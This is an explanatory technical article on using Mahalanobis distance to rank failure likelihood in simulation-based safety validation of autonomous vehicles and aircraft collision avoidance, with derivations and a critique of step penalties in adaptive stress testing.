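# Mahalanobis distance as a measure of failure likelihood in the validation of autonomous systems

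## Finding failures in simulation and asking how likely they are

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean of a distribution, in standard deviations and corrected for correlation between the point's components. The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis published it in 1936. Engineers who test self-driving cars, aircraft and robots in simulation find many ways to make them fail, and want to know which of these failures could plausibly happen in service. A common shortcut is to score each failure by the Mahalanobis distance between the inputs that caused it and the inputs of normal operation, and to treat failures with smaller distances as more likely.

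The shortcut is used in safety validation, which means checking whether a system meets a safety requirement in the setting where it will operate. Road tests alone cannot do this in reasonable time. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a calculation that an automated car would have to drive 725,000 representative miles, without a crash or human help, to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than a human driver. For fatal crashes alone, the figure is 300 million miles. Mathematical proof methods can handle small neural networks but generally not those with millions or billions of parameters, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). That leaves simulation with the software treated as a black box, where testers feed it inputs and watch what it does without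 reasoning about its internals.

### A car, a crosswalk and a pedestrian

A scenario from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), deliberately chosen to be as simple as possible, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A car drives along a two-lane neighbourhood road, with no other traffic, at a target speed of 25 miles per hour (11.17 m/s). Ahead of it is a crosswalk, where a pedestrian 2 m from the middle of the near lane is walking across at 1.4 m/s. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) later describes the scene with the car 35 m from the crosswalk at 11.20 m/s and the pedestrian walking at 1 m/s. With those numbers, a car that never braked would reach the crosswalk in about 3.1 seconds. By then the pedestrian would have walked about 3 m and would be in the road, so the car has to react.

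The *system under test* is the software whose failures the tester seeks, here the program that drives the car. Koren and colleagues adapted the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle, so the car stops at the crosswalk. The adapted rule ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. They say it is not a safe model, and they used it to see whether a search could find the weakness.

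A *disturbance* is an input that the tester controls and the system under test does not. Papers on adaptive stress testing, the search method described below, call it an environment action. At the crosswalk, the disturbance at each time step consists of six numbers: the two components of the pedestrian's acceleration and four errors added to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The simulator applies the disturbance, filters the noisy measurements, lets the driving software respond and advances one step.

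The sequence of disturbances over a whole run is the *disturbance trajectory*. Koren and colleagues tried runs of 50, 75 and 100 steps for one of their search methods, and only 100 steps was long enough to cover the scene. The disturbance trajectory of a 100-step run with one pedestrian is therefore a list of 600 numbers, or a point in a 600-dimensional space, and a second pedestrian doubles the number of dimensions.

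These numbers account for all the randomness in the simulator, so the same disturbance trajectory always produces the same run. The *failure region* is the set of disturbance trajectories that lead to a collision.

The *nominal distribution* is a probability model of the disturbances that pedestrians and sensors produce in ordinary operation. Koren and colleagues used a Gaussian, a bell curve extended to several variables, with its mean at zero, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors read accurately. They admit that a real pedestrian's behaviour could depend on where the car is and how attentive the pedestrian is, and they left a more realistic model to later work. The nominal distribution gives each disturbance trajectory a *density*, which is probability per unit of volume at that point. To get a probability, one has to integrate the density over a region.

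### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three things that a tester may be after. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for a disturbance trajectory, $p(\mathbf{x})$ for its density under the nominal distribution, $f(\mathbf{x})$ for the run that the simulator produces from it, and $\psi$ for the safety property, here that the car does not hit the pedestrian. *Falsification* looks for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi .$$

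The nominal distribution does not appear in this formula, so an absurd failure is as good an answer as an ordinary one. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing trajectory with the highest density:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \ p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi .$$

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system would fail if disturbances came from the nominal distribution:

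$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big] = \int_{F} p(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x} .$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the failure region. The integral on the right gives the same quantity by summing the density over $F$.

A simple example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the tester controls only the pedestrian's acceleration towards the car, which follows a Gaussian and is measured in standard deviations from a mean of zero. The car hits the pedestrian whenever this value is 3 or more. A falsification algorithm might return 7, which is a valid result because the algorithm only has to find a failure. The most likely failure is 3, at the edge of the failure region, where the density is 0.0044, nearly 500 million times the density at 7. The probability of failure is the area under the curve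 beyond 3, which is 0.00135, or about one run in 740.

The density of 0.0044 is not a probability, because it would change if acceleration were measured in other units, whereas the failure probability of 0.00135 would not. The difference matters little in this toy case, since anyone who knows that failures begin at 3 can look up the probability of exceeding it in a table. With 600 numbers and a failure region of unknown shape, no such table exists, and the most-likely failure no longer determines the probability of failure.

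### Why any failure is not enough

A solver that can set the pedestrian's acceleration without limit can hold the pedestrian at the kerb until the car is a metre away, then move them into its path too quickly for any braking rule to prevent a collision. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, make the same point with an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, and conclude that in many domains a tester can almost always reach a failure. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* goes a little further, arguing that even a car with complete knowledge of its surroundings and negligible reaction time would face some crashes it could not avoid.

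So a tester learns very little about the driving software just from knowing that a collision exists. The tester has to rank the failures, and likelihood is the obvious criterion. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) argues that failures in scenarios close to what a system commonly meets often matter more than contrived edge cases, because they are more likely to recur after deployment. This is a sensible way to allocate engineers' time, but it assumes that someone can tell which scenarios are close to normal and how much weight to give that closeness.

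Fixing a failure can also make a system worse in other situations. Some of the failures that Lee and colleagues found in an aircraft collision avoidance system involved two aircraft flying level at different altitudes, one of which suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other just as they were about to pass. The designers could have made the system intervene earlier, but it would then have issued more alerts in ordinary flight. Lee and colleagues thought the manoeuvre was too rare to justify this change without weighing the two risks. To weigh them, a designer needs to know roughly how rare the failure is.

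### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches in simulation for the most likely failure. It treats this search as a sequence of decisions made by a solver, usually a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to make choices that increase a numerical reward.

The solver proposes a disturbance for the next time step. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test respond, and returns how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. A reward function combines these into one number, designed so that any run ending in failure scores higher than any run that does not, and more probable failing runs score higher than less probable ones. The solver uses the reward to choose its next disturbance. When a run ends, in a collision or by running out of time, the simulator resets and the solver tries again, typically thousands of times.

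The crosswalk work uses two kinds of solver. Monte Carlo tree search keeps a branching record of the disturbances it has tried and runs more simulations on the promising branches, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to pick the disturbances. Both solvers only need to reset the simulator, advance it by a step and check whether the run is over, so they don't require access to the internals of the system under test.

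In their 2020 formulation, Koren and colleagues give two reasons for finding the most-likely failure. It shows engineers a way in which the system fails, so that they can fix it, and its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure. This bound applies only to the density of single trajectories. A million slightly different failures, each a little less likely than the most-likely one, can together be far more probable than the most-likely failure and those close to it. Koren and colleagues add that AST needs accurate models of every actor and can settle on a local optimum, in which case the failure it returns is not the most-likely one and the bound does not hold.

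### From aircraft to pedestrians

AST began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) presented AST as a way to test a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the collision avoidance equipment on airliners. These systems track nearby traffic and instruct pilots to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

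The prototype was supplied as a compiled program with its internal state hidden. The solver controlled the disturbances indirectly, by choosing seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Given a seed, the simulator drew the pilots' next commands from a statistical model of air traffic and returned the probability of that draw. To go back to an earlier moment, the solver replayed the seeds that had led there. For encounters between two aircraft, the traffic model was built from a large body of radar data covering all US airspace, so the likelihood of each step was based on measurements.

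Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In one two-aircraft failure, the planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to a first instruction, so one began its climb from underneath the other. In a three-aircraft failure, all three planes received conflicting coordination messages and approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of that flaw and were working on it even though it was rare.

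The search gave the altitude-crossing failure a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which the paper presents only as a relative measure. For the third task, the longer account by Lee and colleagues, whose journal version followed in 2020, quotes results from almost six million simulated encounters. In these, a later ACAS X prototype had a near mid-air collision with probability $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$, or about one encounter in 5,700. This probability can't be calculated from the density, because the density describes a single trajectory, while the probability adds up all the trajectories that fail.

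Even with good traffic data, the likelihood of a failure remained uncertain. The authors judged the sudden vertical manoeuvres to be rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that would have warned the pilots. AST calculates likelihood under the nominal distribution, so any errors in that distribution affect the result.

The only distance used in the aviation work was the gap between the two aircraft at their closest point, which guided the solver towards runs that had almost failed. It did not measure distance from normal behaviour. The crosswalk study had no radar archive to draw on, so Koren and colleagues specified a Gaussian model of the pedestrian and the sensors. They scored each disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean instead of by a known transition probability, and they describe this distance as a proxy for the probability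 of an action.

AST is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems and describes its aim as maximizing the probability of failure modes. This description overstates the result, because a failure mode is a group of similar failures with a common cause, while the search finds one trajectory of high probability density.

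A small distance from normal indicates a likely failure only if two conditions hold. First, disturbance trajectories with smaller distances must have higher densities under a nominal distribution that resembles real use. Second, the density of one trajectory must give some indication of the probability of the whole group of failures around it. The first condition depends on the formula for the distance and on the Gaussian it comes from.

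## The Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian likelihood

Write a disturbance made up of $d$ numbers as a column, $\mathbf{x}$. It can be the disturbance at a single time step or a whole trajectory laid end to end. Its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is

$$M(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})} .$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of the nominal distribution, so $\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}$ lists how far each component lies from its average. $\Sigma$ is the $d \times d$ covariance matrix. Its diagonal contains the variance of each component, which is the square of its standard deviation, and the other entries are covariances, which measure how two components vary together. Multiplying by the inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$, generalizes dividing by the variance to several components. The transpose, $\top$, turns a column into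 a row so that the product is a single number. If one component never varies, or is an exact linear combination of the others, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the tester has to remove that component first.

Mahalanobis developed the measure in the 1920s to compare groups of people by their head and body measurements. He explains in *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta* (1931) that he developed it because Karl Pearson's existing coefficient depended too heavily on sample size. He published *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics* in 1936. According to McLachlan's *Mahalanobis Distance* (1999), studies of skulls were among the first to use the measure.

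The Mahalanobis distance originally measured how far apart the means of two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix were, as Orlov notes in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Mahalanobis distance*. Safety testers replace one of the means with a single disturbance.

With only one component, the formula reduces to $|x-\mu|/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations from the mean. McLachlan illustrates the effect of scale with two bell curves whose centres are one unit apart. If both have a variance of 1, the distance between them is 1. If both have a variance of 1/4, and so a standard deviation of 1/2, the distance is 2, although the centres have not moved. With several uncorrelated components, each is divided by its own standard deviation and the squares add up:

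$$M^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} .$$

The crosswalk model of Koren and colleagues is uncorrelated in this way. They give 0.01 for the pedestrian's lateral acceleration, and 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration and for sensor noise. They write these values as $\sigma$, the usual symbol for a standard deviation, but describe them as the diagonal elements of the covariance matrix, which would make them variances. A longitudinal acceleration of 1.0 lies 10 standard deviations from the mean if 0.1 is a standard deviation, and about 3.2 if it is a variance.

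An example with rounder numbers will serve for the rest of this section. Let the pedestrian's acceleration average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² along the line of walking (longitudinal) and 0.1 m/s² to the side (lateral), and no correlation between the two. A tester has found two failures. In failure A the acceleration is (1.0, 0), purely longitudinal, and in failure B it is (0, 0.3), purely lateral. Then

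$$M_A = \frac{1.0}{0.5} = 2, \qquad M_B = \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 3 .$$

B is much nearer to normal behaviour in Euclidean distance, at 0.3 against 1.0 for A. However, A is nearer in Mahalanobis distance because pedestrians in this model often speed up or slow down but rarely veer. A longitudinal acceleration would have to reach 1.5 m/s² to have the same Mahalanobis distance as B.

### Turning an ellipse into a circle

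All points with the same $M$ lie on an ellipse around the mean, or on an ellipsoid if there are more than two components. In the example, the ellipse for $M=2$ extends 1.0 m/s² longitudinally and 0.2 m/s² laterally, so it passes through A and leaves B outside. Correlation between the components would tilt the ellipse.

The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance after a change of axes that makes this ellipse a circle. First subtract the mean. Then rotate the axes until they line up with the long and short axes of the ellipse. Finally, divide each new coordinate by the standard deviation in its direction. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) uses these steps for a Gaussian model of survey responses. In symbols, $\Sigma = U^{\top}\Lambda U$, where $U$ is the rotation and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the variances $\lambda_j$ along the axes of the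 ellipse. The rotated coordinates are $\mathbf{x}' = U(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$ and the rescaled ones are $z_j = x'_j/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, which gives

$$M^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top} U^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}U\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{x_j'^{\,2}}{\lambda_j} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j^2 .$$

By Pythagoras' theorem, the last sum is the squared length of $\mathbf{z}$. The example needs no rotation, so A moves to (2, 0) and B to (0, 3), which are at distances 2 and 3 from the origin.

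Statisticians call this change of axes *whitening*, and there are several ways to do it. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial anomalies, uses the Cholesky factorisation $\Sigma = CC^{\top}$, where $C$ is lower triangular. The whitened point is then $\mathbf{z} = C^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$, and its squared length is again $M^2$. *Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting* (2024) points out that different choices amount to different rotations of the same sphere. Rotation does not change lengths, so they all give the same distance.

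### Changing the units

Suppose the tester now records lateral acceleration in centimetres per second squared and leaves longitudinal acceleration in metres per second squared. Failure B becomes (0, 30). Its plain distance from the mean rises from 0.3 to 30, while A's stays at 1.0, so A is now nearer. A ranking by plain distance therefore depends on the choice of units. The Mahalanobis distance of B is still 3, because the lateral standard deviation is now 10 and 30/10 = 3.

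The same holds for any invertible linear change, including one that mixes components or shifts the zero point. Let $\mathbf{y} = W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$, where $W$ has an inverse. The mean becomes $W\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{b}$ and the covariance matrix becomes $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. Substituting both into the definition gives

$$M_{\mathbf{y}}^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}W^{\top}\,(W^{\top})^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}W^{-1}\,W(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) = M_{\mathbf{x}}^2 ,$$

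because each $W$ cancels against its inverse. *FoMo-0D* (2024), which presents a model for finding outliers in tables of data, includes this result as a lemma. The tester does have to convert the mean and the covariance matrix along with the disturbance. Nonlinear changes, such as replacing a distance by its logarithm, carry no such guarantee.

### From distance to density

Any distribution with a mean and an invertible covariance matrix has a Mahalanobis distance. The link between this distance and likelihood comes from the Gaussian density, and whitening makes the derivation short.

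After whitening, a Gaussian disturbance becomes $d$ independent numbers, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of one such number is $e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Densities of independent numbers multiply, so the density at $\mathbf{z}$ is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z_j^2/2} = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,e^{-M^2/2} .$$

Going back from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{x}$ multiplies volumes by $|\Sigma|^{1/2}$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix. This factor is the product of the standard deviations along the axes of the ellipse. The same probability now occupies a volume larger by that factor, so the density has to shrink by the same factor:

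$$p(\mathbf{x}) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{-1/2}\,e^{-M^2/2} .$$

Taking natural logarithms gives

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}M^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

Only the first term depends on the disturbance. For two failures under the same Gaussian, the other two terms cancel:

$$\log\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_A)}{p(\mathbf{x}_B)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_B^2 - M_A^2\big) .$$

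Under a fixed Gaussian, sorting failures from smallest to largest Mahalanobis distance gives exactly the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest density. This equivalence is the best argument for using the distance as a measure of likelihood.

In the example, $|\Sigma|^{1/2}$ is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the density at the mean is 1/(2π × 0.05), or 3.18. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The density is 3.18 × $e^{-2}$ = 0.43 at failure A and 3.18 × $e^{-4.5}$ = 0.035 at failure B. The density at A is therefore about 12 times the density at B, which agrees with the ratio formula, $e^{(9-4)/2} = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$. Converting both accelerations to feet per second squared would divide both densities by about 10.8 and leave their ratio unchanged.

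### The square and the constants

A tester who reports $M$ alone ranks the failures by likelihood but does not show how much their likelihoods differ, because density depends on the square of the distance. The following densities are relative to the density at the mean.

| Distance $M$ | Density relative to the mean, $e^{-M^2/2}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.00034 |
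| 5 | 0.0000037 |
| 6 | 0.000000015 |

Moving from a distance of 1 to 2 lowers the density by a factor of 4.5, while moving from 5 to 6 lowers it by a factor of about 245. The density of a failure at 6 is about 730,000 times lower than that of a failure at 3. Squaring the distance does not change the ranking of single disturbances, since the larger of two distances also has the larger square. It can change the ranking of runs when a tester adds up the distances over the steps of each run.

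The constants matter when the failures being compared do not share one Gaussian. Suppose longitudinal acceleration has a mean of zero for both adults and children, but a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² for adults and 1.0 m/s² for children, and that an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² causes a collision in either case. The adult's acceleration has a distance of 1 and a density of 0.48. The child's has a smaller distance, 0.5, but also a lower density, 0.35, because the wider model spreads the same total probability over a larger range. Ranking by distance would therefore make the child's failure the more likely one, even though the adult's has the higher density. The reversal comes from the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|$, which the distance omits.

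Koren and colleagues define their distance relative to the expected disturbance in the current simulation state, so the mean could change from step to step. In their experiments, the mean was always zero and the covariance matrix was fixed, so the constants cancel in comparisons between runs with the same number of steps and pedestrians.

### Distance and dimension

A single Gaussian variable falls at least three standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, about once in 370 draws. A Mahalanobis distance of at least 3 becomes much more common when a disturbance has more components, because each component adds a nonnegative term $z_j^2$ to the squared distance. A disturbance can therefore be far from the mean even if none of its components is unusual.

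In whitened form, $M^2$ is the sum of the squares of $d$ independent Gaussian variables $z_j$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so by definition it follows the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) calls this result well known and cites a 1979 textbook. Each $z_j^2$ averages 1, so $M^2$ averages $d$. *Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting* accordingly recommends comparing $M^2$ with the dimension to judge whether a deviation is large.

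In two dimensions the chance of a distance of at least $m$ has a simple form:

$$P(M \ge m) = e^{-m^2/2} .$$

For $m=3$ this is $e^{-4.5}$, or 1.1%. In six dimensions two more terms appear:

$$P(M \ge m) = e^{-m^2/2}\left(1 + \frac{m^2}{2} + \frac{m^4}{8}\right) .$$

For $m=3$ the bracket is 1 + 4.5 + 10.125 = 15.625, which raises the chance to 17%. *Confidence Analysis of Standard Deviational Ellipse* (Wang, Shi and Miao, 2015) derives recursion formulas for any number of dimensions. The table below applies the chi-squared law to disturbances of the sizes that occur at the crosswalk.

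| Components in the disturbance | Average $M^2$ | Chance of $M \ge 3$ | Distance exceeded in 1% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one acceleration) | 1 | 0.27% | 2.6 |
| 2 (both accelerations of a pedestrian) | 2 | 1.1% | 3.0 |
| 6 (the same, with four sensor errors) | 6 | 17% | 4.1 |
| 12 (two pedestrians, with sensor errors) | 12 | 70% | 5.1 |

A distance of 3 is therefore rare for a pedestrian's acceleration alone but ordinary for one full step of the simulation. For a 100-step run with 600 components, a typical distance is about 24.5. Readers can't tell from a distance whether a failure is unusual unless they also know the number of components.

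The chi-squared distribution can also be used to check the Gaussian model. McLachlan describes computing the squared distance of every observation in a sample and comparing the results with this distribution. If far more recorded disturbances lie at large distances than the distribution predicts, the Gaussian describes them poorly. The squared distances follow the chi-squared distribution only approximately when the mean and covariance matrix are estimated from the same sample.

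These tail probabilities are upper limits on the probability of failure. If the nearest failure lies at distance $m$, the system can fail only when a disturbance reaches that distance or goes beyond it. The true probability can be lower because the tail covers deviations in every direction. The 1.1% for a distance of 3 in two dimensions, for example, includes a pedestrian who slows down and stays out of the car's way. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the car hits the pedestrian at accelerations of 3 standard deviations or more towards it, the limit is 0.0027 and the true probability is half of that, because deviations away from the car are harmless. For the same distance, the limit is 17% with six components and 70% with twelve, which is too loose to guide design decisions.

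## How adaptive stress testing turns distances into a score

An AST solver receives a reward after each step, and the run's score is the sum of these rewards. At the crosswalk, the Mahalanobis distance of each disturbance determines the penalty for that step. Published formulas for converting distance into a penalty differ, and the choice of formula determines whether the score ranks whole runs by likelihood.

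### The three cases of the reward

The intended reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run has reached a failure} \\ -\alpha - \beta\,\ell & \text{if time has run out without a failure} \\ -c(\mathbf{x}_t) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $c$ is the penalty for that step, which is larger for less likely disturbances. A run that reaches the time limit without a failure receives a constant penalty $\alpha$ plus an amount that grows with $\ell$, the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. In the crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues set this end-of-run penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 per metre. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses 100,000 plus 10,000 per metre.

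The penalty for a run without a failure must exceed the summed Mahalanobis distances of any failing run, or the solver could score higher by avoiding failure. AST Toolbox's *Tutorial*, the guide to a public Python package for AST, limits each acceleration of a single pedestrian to between -1 and 1 and each sensor error to between -3 and 3. With the variances in its code, the largest possible Mahalanobis distance for one step is 21.7, and 50 such steps add up to 1,084. A penalty of 100,000 far exceeds that total, so even the least likely failing run outscores every run without a failure.

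The distance $\ell$ speeds up the search but does not affect the ranking of failures, because a failing run never incurs the penalty. The 2020 formulation by Koren and colleagues also allows a guiding term at every ordinary step. That term does affect the ranking, so a tester who uses it should remove it before comparing failures.

In aviation, Lee and colleagues used the same three cases, with a non-negative constant for reaching a failure and the miss distance as the penalty. They chose not to distinguish degrees of failure, so once the solver has found one, it searches only for more likely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) modifies this reward to account for severity as well, so the highest-scoring failure need not be the most likely one.

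The original papers contain conflicting signs. In the 2020 formulation, the ordinary step reward is $-g$, with a recommended $g$ proportional to $\log P$, where $P$ is the disturbance's probability. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the reward as $-\log P$. Taken literally, both formulas would reward the solver for unlikely disturbances. These two papers and the 2019 one also set $\alpha$ to −100,000 in an expression that already has a minus sign, which would turn the penalty into a bonus.

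The surrounding text shows that the intended cost is $c = -\log p$. Koren and Kochenderfer say that more likely disturbances incur smaller penalties, and the public code subtracts 100,000 from the score of a run without a crash. Lee and colleagues give the step reward as $+\log p$, as does *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021).

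### Why the logarithms add up

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent, with a density $p(\mathbf{x}_t \mid s_t)$ that may depend on the simulator's current state $s_t$. The density of a run of $T$ steps is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$p(\mathbf{x}_0,\dots,\mathbf{x}_{T-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(\mathbf{x}_t \mid s_t), \qquad -\log p(\mathbf{x}_0,\dots,\mathbf{x}_{T-1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} -\log p(\mathbf{x}_t \mid s_t).$$

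Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so a penalty of $-\log p$ per step makes it maximize the density of the whole run, which is the product of the step densities. Suppose three steps have densities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01. The penalties are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, which add up to about 4.6, or $-\log 0.01$.

The product can replace the sum because the logarithm always increases, so the run with the largest log density also has the largest density. Lee and colleagues instead justify the replacement by the convexity of the logarithm. If neighbouring steps depend on each other in ways that the state does not capture, the product is no longer the density of the run.

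The sum also has to give every step the same weight. Many reinforcement learning methods give later rewards less weight by applying a discount factor below 1. Lee and colleagues set the factor to 1 so that the score accounts for likelihood properly, and Koren and colleagues did the same in 2021. The crosswalk study used 0.99 for its neural-network solver, as does the AST Toolbox tutorial. At 0.99, a disturbance 50 steps into a run is penalized only about 60% as much as the same disturbance at the start. Training therefore slightly rewards the solver for placing its unlikely disturbances late in the run.

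For a Gaussian with a fixed covariance matrix, the cost of one step is

$$-\log p(\mathbf{x}_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}M_t^2 + K, \qquad K = \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi ,$$

where $M_t$ is the distance at step $t$. A run of $T$ steps costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum M_t^2 + TK$. The term $TK$ cancels between runs of the same length.

If the steps are independent, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the whole trajectory is the sum of the squared distances at each step, $\sum M_t^2$. Ranking runs by this sum is therefore the same as treating each run as one long disturbance and ranking by its distance from the mean. Adding up the unsquared distances gives a different quantity.

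### Three step costs in use

The crosswalk study used a step cost of $\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance. Koren and Kochenderfer used $M$ itself in 2019 and 2020. The Gaussian model in all of these papers implies a step cost of $M^2/2$.

The 2020 formulation recommends a step term proportional to the log probability, because such terms add up to the log probability of the run, but only two of its three examples follow this advice. The example with a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart uses the log density of the force that disturbs the cart. The aircraft example uses the log of a known transition probability. The crosswalk example uses $M$, which is not a linear function of the log density under its Gaussian.

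The public code also uses $M$. In AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward*, the function computes the squared distance, takes its square root and returns the negative, without applying a logarithm. The tutorial describes the step reward as $-\log(1+M)$, using the Mahalanobis distance in place of the likelihood. This matches the older cost of $\log(1+M)$, but the code printed beneath the description returns $-M$.

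In the toolbox, at least, the crosswalk values of 0.1 and 0.01 are variances rather than standard deviations, because the code places them on the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

In the code, the function returns 0 whenever the simulator reports a crash, whatever disturbance the solver applied on that step. This can distort a score considerably, because a sudden lurch by the pedestrian goes unpenalized if it causes a collision within the same step. The formula of Lee and colleagues includes every disturbance up to the failure.

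*POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) presents a public package in the Julia programming language that sums log-likelihoods instead of using the distance. Moss, who had contributed to the AST Toolbox, wrote the new package mainly for speed and for compatibility with other Julia tools, so it should not be read as a correction of the toolbox's step cost.

### A case where the ranking reverses

Suppose two failing runs have ten steps each. In run A, the pedestrian and the sensors deviate slightly from the mean at every step, with $M=1$ each time. In run B, everything stays at the mean for nine steps, and $M=5$ on the other step.

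| Score (lower means likelier) | Run A | Run B | Ranked likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of $\log(1+M)$ | 6.9 | 1.8 | B |
| Sum of $M$ | 10 | 5 | B |
| Sum of $M^2/2$ | 5 | 12.5 | A |

Under the Gaussian, the density of run A is about 1,800 times that of run B ($e^{12.5-5} = e^{7.5}$). Both unsquared costs rank the runs in the opposite order. Reading the sum of $M$ as a negative log density would make run B appear about 150 times likelier than run A.

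The Gaussian ranking is easy to check against intuition when each disturbance has a single component. A draw deviates by at least one standard deviation, in either direction, about a third of the time, and by at least five about once in 1.7 million draws. Ten deviations in a row of at least one standard deviation are therefore much more likely than a single deviation of at least five.

The reversal comes from how each cost grows with distance:

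| $M$ at one step | $\log(1+M)$ | $M$ | $M^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 10 | 50 |

Compared with the Gaussian penalty $M^2/2$, a penalty of $M$ is too large for distances below 2 and too small for distances above 2. The logarithmic penalty grows even more slowly. Doubling a distance from 5 to 10 adds 0.6 to it, but 37.5 to the Gaussian penalty.

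The choice of step penalty affects the search as well as the ranking afterwards. Suppose a collision requires a total push of 10 standard deviations in one direction, which the solver can divide over ten steps as it likes. The Gaussian penalty is 5 if the push is even and 50 if it all comes in one step, so the solver should spread it out. With a penalty of $M$ per step, the total is 10 either way. With $\log(1+M)$, the total is 6.9 for an even push and 2.4 for a single-step push, so the solver should put it all in one step. Two testers with the same simulator and the same Gaussian could therefore find different kinds of failure just because they chose different step penalties.

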